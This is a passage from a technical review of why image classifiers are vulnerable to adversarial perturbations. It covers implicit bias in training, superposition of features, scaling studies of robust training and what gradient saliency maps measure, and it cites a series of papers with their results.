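Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extended the law to other data distributions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proved a version for classifiers, which again need about nd weights to combine low training error with stable predictions.

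The law also has limited bearing on adversarial examples. It puts a lower bound on the steepest slope anywhere in input space, but the slope near a typical image could still be tiny. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. Having enough weights makes a smooth fit possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will be robust.

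### Which perfect fit does training find?

A network large enough to fit its training images perfectly can do so with many different settings of its weights. Gradient descent tends to reach particular settings, even without a penalty that favours them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, and many think it explains why large networks classify new images so well.

For ReLU networks and two classes, theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe where training leads. The usual loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down. They approach a solution to

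minimise ½‖θ‖²  subject to  y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ contains all the weights and f is the network's score. In other words, training looks for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The theorems assume infinitely small training steps and a network that already classifies every training example correctly. They guarantee only that the solution meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, so it may not be the best one.

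In a linear classifier without a bias term, keeping the weights small makes the score change more gradually, which puts the decision boundary as far from the data as possible. A bias term can prevent this because training also keeps the bias small. Nar and colleagues explained tilted boundaries this way. Suppose class A lies at (11, 5) and class B at (9, 5). The table compares two classifiers that score A as 1 and B as −1.

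| | Widest margin | Smallest weights and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1.923) |
| Bias | −10 | −0.385 |
| Sum of squares | 101 | 4.85 |
| Distance from each point to the boundary | 1 | 0.46 |

Training leads to the second classifier. An attacker can fool it by changing the second input value by 0.52, although that value is the same in both classes. Subtracting the average input would solve the problem here, but a layer that follows a ReLU layer receives inputs that are never negative, so they rarely average zero.

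Nar and colleagues proposed a remedy, "differential training", which computes the loss from differences between examples of opposite classes. This cancels out whatever the classes share, and they proved that a linear classifier trained this way reaches the widest margin. Applying the same loss to the last hidden layer of a deep network did not work, because a wide margin there doesn't guarantee one in the input. A squared loss on the differences did work on a two-class CIFAR-10 task, where PGD failed to find adversarial examples for most images. This version also changed the form of the loss, so its success doesn't show that the tilt made the original network fragile.

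### Small weights and a nearby boundary

With a hidden layer, small weights can bring the boundary much closer to the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with d training examples, half in each class. Example x_j has the value √d in position j and zeros elsewhere. Two different networks can classify these examples using one hidden ReLU unit per example. The figures below are for d = 10,000, so each input has a Euclidean length of 100.

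| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of hidden unit j | 2x_j/d | x_j/d |
| Bias of every hidden unit | −1 | 0 |
| Score on every training example | 1 on the correct side | 1 on the correct side |
| Sum of squared hidden weights and biases | 10,004 | 1 |
| ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary | 50 | 1.4 |

In the robust network, the negative bias keeps each unit switched off except near its own example. In the fragile network, the units for all the other examples are close to switching on. An attacker can therefore slightly activate all 5,000 units of the opposite class at once, and their small contributions add up. The fragile network has much smaller weights, so the minimisation above favours it over the robust network.

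Vardi and colleagues proved that the problem goes well beyond this example. They considered m training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fair share in each class. A two-layer network exists whose boundary is a distance of order √d from every example. But every two-layer network that training can approach has a boundary within order √(d/m), however many hidden units it has. A single vector fools all of these networks on every training example. It is proportional to

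Σ_i y_i x_i

the sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's. The attacker subtracts it from examples of the first class and adds it to those of the second. Because the vector depends only on the data, the result also explains why adversarial examples transfer between such networks.

The theorem covers at most about d training examples, or about √d if they point in random directions. In experiments with random inputs and labels, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the smallest score, and a single short perturbation changed the predictions for all of these. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile.

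### Clusters and averaged features

A result about training examples could just reflect memorisation, so Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied robustness on new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. They proved that a two-layer network trained on somewhat more than k examples classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, even if it has far more weights than examples. However, its decision boundary is only about √(d/k) from those inputs.

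Again, a robust network exists, with one hidden unit per cluster and only the unit for the input's own cluster active. A linear classifier illustrates what goes wrong in training. Its weights are the sum of all the cluster centres, each given the sign of its label. An input's own centre is enough to give it the right score, but an attacker can change that score by moving the input along all k centre directions at once. With d = 10,000 and k = 25, the decision boundary is about 50 from a cluster centre for the robust network and 20 for the linear classifier. Frei and colleagues proved that trained networks, although they aren't linear, are sensitive to all k centres in the same way. Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't have this weakness when the clusters are compact, so the data alone don't cause it.

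*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) showed how this fragility develops during training. When gradient descent starts from small weights, every hidden unit for a class ends up with nearly the same weights, proportional to the average of that class's cluster centres. If the training labels identify the cluster and not just the class, each unit learns a single centre instead. Combining the cluster predictions then gives a two-class network whose boundary is at a distance of order √d from the data. Detailed labels alone don't guarantee this, because other weights also classify the clusters correctly but remain fragile.

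All three of these results cover only two-layer ReLU networks, and each has further conditions.

| Result | Training | Data | Boundary of a robust network | Boundary after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Unlimited time | m nearly perpendicular examples | Order √d | Order √(d/m) |
| Frei and colleagues | Unlimited time | k nearly perpendicular clusters | Order √d | Order √(d/k) |
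| Li, Pan and colleagues | Limited time, first layer only | k perpendicular clusters, with d at least of order k¹⁰ | Order √d | Order √(d/k) |

Li, Pan and colleagues also tested deeper networks. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the ten class labels. The network trained on ten labels was more robust to ℓ2 attacks when both had to choose between the two groups. They found the same result on MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even digits. This supports the idea that coarse labels encourage fragile features, but ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and still have a robust accuracy of 0% at the usual perturbation budget. Each class may contain many clusters, though nobody has shown that labelling them would remove the remaining fragility.

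Implicit bias doesn't always lead to fragile networks. Min and Vidal proved that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version lets training find robust networks on similar clusters. But training may approach a robust solution too slowly to be useful. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden units trained on two points, −1 and +1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the best position, but its distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln(t). Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

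### What larger networks and datasets have achieved

If the shortage of data and weights limits adversarial training, adding both should help. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The loss under attack closely followed the formula

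loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The last term, E, remains however large N and D become, and it is lower when the synthetic images are more realistic.

The fit implied that, with good synthetic images, networks and datasets should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with the older network's 70.69%. Using more computation raised robust accuracy to 73.71%, a record at the time.

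The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The study's best network took a little over 10²¹ operations to train, so the prediction extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. The prediction also assumes the same training method and type of network, and a better method could change it.

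To find out why accuracy should level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. After three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these images, the team judged 727 of them invalid because the perturbation had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. If people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. Some of the network's apparent errors therefore occur because the perturbation budget lets an attacker change what a picture shows. But the other 1,902 errors, more than 70% of the total, are still failures of the network. Without the invalid images, its accuracy rises only to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

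Adding more data to ordinary training has helped less. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections. The attacks used random noise, masks and common image corruptions, not gradients, so these gains may not carry over to worst-case perturbations.

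## Does packing many features into few neurons cause the fragility?

Even if ordinary training favours fragile weights, that doesn't explain what an attack exploits inside the network. One proposal is that attacks work because networks store too many features in too few neurons. A feature here is anything about the input that a network represents, such as fur or a curved edge, whether or not it predicts the label.

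A layer with n neurons outputs n numbers, which we can treat as a point in n-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in this space. The layer's output is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a layer can store more than n features if their directions are not all perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition.

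### Three features in a plane

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores three features as vectors of length 1, spaced 120° apart. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's output with that feature's vector. Any two of the vectors have a dot product of −½, so if the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the reading of the first is

a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

Raising one feature by δ raises its own reading by δ and lowers each of the other two readings by δ/2. The change in the other two readings is called interference.

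Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. When the first two features are active at that strength, their readings drop to ½, and when all three are, every reading is zero.

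An attacker can activate features in combinations that natural images rarely contain. If the second and third features both rise by δ, the first reading falls by δ, although the first feature hasn't changed. With more features, these side effects add up. If 400 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, changing every one of them by 0.01 in the right direction moves the target's reading by 0.4. A linear classifier computes the same kind of sum, with weights in place of the overlaps.

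Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks can learn thresholds that remove the small amounts of interference found in ordinary inputs. A coordinated attack can push interference above those thresholds, and the false readings it creates in one layer can help the attack in the next.

The effect within a single layer is smaller when the attack is limited by the ℓ2 length of the change to the features. If k unit vectors are spread evenly through n dimensions, a change of length ε can move the reading of one feature by at most ε√(k/n). For the three vectors in the plane, that is 1.22ε, compared with ε if each feature had its own dimension. Ten features per dimension would only roughly triple the attacker's effect, so superposition would probably have to act over several layers to explain extreme fragility.

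### Where the idea came from

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x and then restore it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network with two hidden dimensions had to store five features. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

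To measure superposition, they divided the sum of the squared weights in W by the number of hidden dimensions. This ratio approximates the number of features per dimension, because each stored feature has a vector of length about 1. They then attacked the networks with perturbations whose ℓ2 length was up to 10% of the average input's. These networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error. As superposition increased, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

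The measure is a poor choice for many other networks, because multiplying all their weights by a constant changes it without changing their predictions. Here the same matrix stores and reads the features, so rescaling it would spoil the reconstruction. A more serious problem is that Elhage and colleagues varied superposition by changing how sparse the features were, which also changed the data. A network that stores more features may also be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to exploit.

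Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that other theories explain such examples without it. But they pointed out that the interference would remain even with unlimited data, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a classification problem in which they could control superposition. Each input has a block of values for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. They can therefore recompute the true label after any perturbation, which nobody can do for photographs. A linear network compresses the input into m hidden values, h = W_e x, and computes one score per class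 from them. When m is smaller than k, the class directions must overlap.

Let w_s and w_t be the directions along which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target class. The ℓ2 perturbation that most increases the target's score relative to the original's is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, the inputs for a third class c change roughly in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). If all the class directions were perpendicular, this product would be zero, and the attack would change only the inputs for the original and target classes. When the directions overlap, the attack also changes inputs unrelated to either class.

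The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the direction this formula gives for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which a gradient attack should follow anyway, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A version with ReLU outputs gave almost the same figures.

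Experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, none of the 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget changed the prediction without also changing the true label. The table shows robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 as the number of classes per dimension increases.

| Hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
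|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the problem harder, but that can't explain the whole pattern. A network with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy, while one with only eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%.

Stevinson and colleagues also used overlaps to explain transfer. Rotating all the features in a hidden layer leaves the best attack unchanged, because rotation preserves their dot products. Two networks should therefore share adversarial examples if they arrange their features the same way, even if their hidden values differ. To test this, the researchers varied how often features occurred together in the training data. When the features were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred.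 When features came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

### The same test on photographs

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and added a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect every other class's score. In one example, an attack that changed the network's prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the "ship" score and lowered the "horse" score. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

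| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The same trend appeared in a ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, so the trend doesn't depend on the narrow layer making the network inaccurate. But the correlation only shows which other scores change once an attack has shifted the narrow layer's output towards the target class, not why a tiny change to the pixels can shift that output so far.

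The last column is a bigger problem for the superposition account because giving the ten classes ten dimensions instead of two barely improved accuracy under attack. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with clean accuracy, so Stevinson and colleagues take the flat figures under attack as evidence that fragility isn't just a result of low capacity. But the figures also show that removing most of the overlap between class directions doesn't make an image classifier robust. The important interference could be in earlier layers, which this analysis doesn't measure, as Arora (2026) notes in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

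Stevinson and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay could create overlaps without a narrow layer. As they increased weight decay, the number of directions accounting for 95% of the variation in the network's final representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that standard regularisation may therefore make networks more vulnerable. The higher correlation alone doesn't establish that, because the correlation also rose in the experiment above while accuracy under attack hardly changed.

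### Changing robustness and measuring superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, but only in toy models. They trained 30 networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and varied how often the features were active. With the earlier attack method, features per dimension and vulnerability correlated at about 0.99. With a more standard gradient attack, vulnerability still rose with superposition but dropped sharply when the networks stored features in pairs of opposite directions. The arrangement of the features therefore matters as well as their number.

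They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition.

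Nobody has a method for directly changing superposition in a full-sized image network, so Gorton and Lewis could only vary robustness in ResNet18. They compared an ordinary ImageNet network with three adversarially trained ones, whose training perturbations were limited to ℓ2 sizes of 1, 3 and 5. To estimate superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's output as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis inferred that these networks had less superposition, and said they had no hypothesis for what else could reduce the error.

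One alternative explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, so their layers vary in fewer ways and are easier to describe with a few entries, whether or not the features overlap. Arora also cautions that untested confounds limit what we can infer about interference from this measure.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries were active for clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks activate many features at once. FGSM raised it only to 128, even though single-step attacks can fool many ImageNet networks. The autoencoders may also activate extra entries for any unusual image, and the comparison didn't include images with random noise as a control.

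Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples. Their explanation of transfer follows that of Elhage and colleagues. The table compares these explanations with those from other accounts.

| Fact | Explanation from superposition | Explanation from another account |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | Attackers can change a feature's reading through the features that overlap with it | Many small changes add up in a linear score |
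| Perturbations look like noise | They combine many unrelated features | They point away from the directions in which images vary |
| Attacks transfer | Correlations in the data lead networks to similar arrangements | Networks learn the same predictive patterns |
| Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy | With less superposition, the network can store fewer features | The network gives up fragile patterns that help accuracy |
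| Robust networks are easier to interpret | Each neuron represents fewer unrelated features | The network relies more on patterns that people use |
| Networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images | Perturbations contain combinations of useful features | Perturbations contain predictive non-robust features |

Because other accounts also cover these facts, the list shows that superposition is a possible explanation, but not that it is the right one.

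### When robust networks store more features

If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it often does the opposite. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated p_i, the share of the total activation that belonged to dictionary entry i. They then defined the effective number of features as

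F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equally active entries give F = 4, while four entries with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the activity give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. On toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

The effect of adversarial training on the effective number of features depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The number up to doubled in two-class problems but fell by up to 60% in ten-class problems. Single-layer MNIST networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the number in the deepest layers rose by up to four times.

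These results contradict the claim that networks can become robust only by reducing superposition. They don't necessarily conflict with Gorton and Lewis's, because ImageNet's thousand classes make it a much harder task for a ResNet18, and Bereska and colleagues also found fewer features when tasks were hard relative to network size. But F measures how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary, not how much the features interfere. A network could store more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps.

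Even when adversarial training reduces superposition, something else may make the network robust. In the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarially trained networks stored fewer features than ordinary ones, and the features they dropped were non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Dropping these features could make a network more robust and also leave fewer features to pack together. Robustness would then be correlated with lower superposition even if interference did not reduce robustness.

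### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples. Their synthetic networks support this, although a small amount of superposition did little damage in the five-dimensional network.

A classifier can be fragile without superposition. The logistic regression that confuses 3s with 7s has no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features. Its 784 pixels share one dimension in the sense that they all affect a single score, but Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition also requires that the network can approximately recover each feature's strength, and nobody can recover 784 pixel values from one number. Even a classifier with only two input values can be fragile if its boundary is tilted.

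Superposition and non-robust features are compatible explanations, since one is about how a network stores patterns and the other about which patterns predict the label. But they differ on whether extra neurons would make a network robust. If interference is the only cause, a network with a separate dimension for every feature should be robust. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with one strong feature and many weak ones, extra dimensions wouldn't help, because any highly accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features, which an attacker can reverse.

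Interference alone does not easily explain the relabelling experiment, in which a network learns to classify photographs from perturbations with apparently wrong labels. If a perturbation towards "cat" only raised unrelated features that happened to overlap with "cat" in the first network, a second network with different overlaps should learn little about cats from it. But an attack on overlapping features usually changes the target feature too. In the three-feature example, the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising the first reading is proportional to (1, −½, −½), so the first feature changes most. A second network could learn from that change, but it would then be learning a real predictive pattern.

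### Features, bugs and the shape of the network

In 2023, one interpretability researcher argued that adversarial examples are mostly features of the data rather than bugs in the network, and considered the relabelling experiment the strongest evidence. Some perturbations fool one network but are useless for training another. However, Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack's loss to produce them, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly find real features. The researcher considered the transfer of adversarial examples between networks inconclusive, because networks trained on the same task could also learn the same mistakes.

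The same researcher used the shape of networks as evidence that superposition does not cause the fragility. A narrow layer has fewer dimensions in which to store its features, so deep, narrow networks should have more superposition than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy. If superposition caused the fragility, the deep, narrow networks should also be less robust. But *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that they were more robust.

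Another researcher replied that the superposition account doesn't predict this difference. If two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, they might have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. The critic answered that if each layer has to carry a certain amount of information about the image, a thin layer must carry more per neuron. That is reasonable for a single layer, but a deep network can spread its computation over more layers and doesn't have to keep every feature in each one.

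Huang and colleagues' results don't settle the argument. They compared networks that needed the same amount of computation, not networks with the same number of weights or the same accuracy. Robustness increased as they made the networks deeper and narrower, until blocks made up about 70% of the combined total of blocks and width factors, and then fell rapidly. They also trained all the networks adversarially, so the comparison provides little evidence about why ordinary networks are fragile.

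The effect of a layer's width also depends on its position in the network. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that narrowing either of the first two stages of an adversarially trained network reduced its robustness, while moderately narrowing the last stage could increase it. Neither architecture study measured superposition. We can't tell how densely a layer packs its features from its width alone, because Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can add features to wide networks and remove them from narrow ones.

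## What does a saliency map measure, and what do the accounts say about it?

Most saliency maps display the same kind of gradient that attackers follow, but are meant to show which pixels matter to a prediction. For an ordinary network, the map usually looks noisy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Each account of adversarial examples suggests a different interpretation of that noise.

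### Four kinds of map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined the basic gradient map by analogy with a linear classifier. If the score for class c is w·x + b, the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, so they approximated it by a linear function near the given image and used the gradient of the logit, ∇ₓz_c(x), in place of the weights. Each pixel's brightness is the largest absolute value among the gradient's three colour entries for that pixel. The brightest pixels are therefore those that need the smallest change to alter the score by a given amount. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose method used more supervision than image labels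 alone.

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can differ greatly from a pixel's contribution to the score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and must account for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the actual image x, and multiplies the average by x − x′. In the example, with a baseline of 0, this gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. The pixels' attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

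Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) tried to reduce the noise in saliency maps by averaging the maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. They had noticed that a single pixel's gradient entries could change sharply between two pictures that look identical and get the same label. The table compares these maps with a fourth, gradient times input. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each g_i is a sample of Gaussian noise.

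| Map | Formula | Result for a linear score w·x + b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇z_c(x) | w |
| Gradient times input | x ⊙ ∇z_c(x) | x ⊙ w |
| Integrated gradients | (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇z_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα | (x − x′) ⊙ w |
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σ_i ∇z_c(x + g_i) | w |

Multiplying by the input makes sense for a linear score, because w_i x_i is the amount pixel i adds to the total. But it always gives zero importance to a pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises the ball.

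SmoothGrad worked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and averaging more than about 50 noisy copies made little further difference. On a 224 × 224 picture, 10% noise has an ℓ2 length of about 39, more than 200 times that of the perturbations Shamir and colleagues used to fool an ImageNet network. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes a network's average behaviour over a far wider region than an attacker needs to search. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise in the raw map reflects how the network decides or is just meaningless local variation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as uncertain.

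These methods measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The slopes that an attack follows

Attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, while a gradient map shows the gradient of one logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, write out how the two are related:

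∇L = −∇z_y + Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

Here y is the correct class and p_j is the probability of class j. Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can rewrite this as

∇L = Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

FGSM thus uses a weighted sum of the same logit gradients that saliency maps display. With two classes and 99% confidence in the correct one, the loss gradient is 0.01 times the difference between the two logit gradients. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient, so the small factor doesn't weaken the attack.

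A map of the probability p_y is even closer to the attack. Since p_y = exp(−L), its gradient is −p_y∇L, whose entries have the same relative sizes as those of the loss gradient. The brightest pixels in this map are therefore the ones that a one-step ℓ2 attack changes most.

This connection is evidence that the noise in the maps isn't just an artefact of the calculation. If the scattered bright pixels had no effect on the output, changing the image along the gradient would not fool the network so easily. But the gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to the image. In ordinary networks the gradient can change considerably within the perturbation budget, which is why many small steps fool them more often than one large step.

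### What each account implies for the noise

Most research on the causes of adversarial examples did not examine saliency maps, so several entries in this table are inferences.

| Account | What the map of an ordinary network should show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Real sensitivity, spread over many pixels | Exact for linear models, inferred for deep ones |
| High-dimensional geometry | Nothing specific, because the theorems limit distances and not directions | No test |
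| Off-manifold directions | Changes that natural images hardly ever undergo | Inferred, with indirect measurements |
| Non-robust features | Predictive patterns that people may not recognise | Inferred from the relabelling experiments |
| Bias of training | Patterns of the class that are absent from this image | Tested on simple datasets |
| Superposition | Inputs for unrelated features that overlap with the class | Follows from the formula for synthetic linear networks, inferred for others |

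For a linear classifier, the gradient map is the weight vector, so it measures sensitivity exactly and is the same for every image. People may be unable to interpret the pattern of weights, as with Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of 3s and 7s, so a correct map can still look like noise.

The earlier example of a tilted boundary shows how the off-manifold account applies to saliency maps. The classifier's score is x₁ + 10x₂, but only x₁ depends on the class. The gradient is (1, 10), so the map shows x₂ as ten times as important as x₁, although on natural data x₂ contributes at most 0.1 to a score of about 1. For the input (1, 0.005), gradient times input gives (1, 0.05), which is closer to what determines the prediction. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, the part of the map along directions the data doesn't use would largely be left over from before training.

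Shamir and colleagues' measurements fit this reading, since nearly all of a perturbation's effect came from directions off their rough approximation of the data manifold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites a related 2023 argument that people can make sense of gradients when those gradients lie on the part of the manifold relevant to the task.

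According to Ilyas and colleagues, the scattered pixels may be useful evidence, so a faithful map need not make sense to a person. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the most accurate classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 2.94 and each weak feature a weight of 0.06. The map therefore has one bright entry and 10,000 faint ones. But the weak features together add about 18 to the score of the correct class, while the strong one adds 2.94. Removing the faint entries to tidy the map would erase about six sevenths of the evidence that the classifier uses.

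### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret raised a different objection, which applies to maps made from logits whatever causes adversarial examples. Take any function g of the image and add it to all of a network's logits:

z̃_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x) for every class c

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function.

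Suppose a two-class network has logits x₁ and −x₁, so its prediction depends only on the first input value. Adding 100x₂ to both logits leaves every prediction and probability unchanged, but the gradient of the first logit becomes (1, 100). The saliency map for that logit now highlights x₂, which has no influence on the classification. The loss gradient that an attacker would follow stays the same, because it depends on the logit gradients only through their differences. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same attributions for networks with identical outputs. Logit maps fail this requirement if we treat the probabilities as the output.

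*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem using Grad-CAM, which combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map. After this kind of change to the network, the map computed from logits no longer located a soccer ball correctly, while the one computed from probabilities stayed the same.

The argument proves that a logit map can be misleading, not that ordinary training makes it so. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients, but this is a possibility, not a measurement. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves were puzzled that logit maps have as much structure as they do. They suggested that a network contains an implicit model of what each class looks like,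 with density

p(x | c) ∝ exp(z_c(x))

if all classes are equally common. The logit gradient is then the gradient of log p(x | c), which points towards more typical images of the class. The more closely this implicit model matches the real data, the clearer the map should be.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with penalties that improved or worsened the match. They then generated images by adjusting pixels to increase each network's logits, and labeled the images with a separate classifier.

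| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
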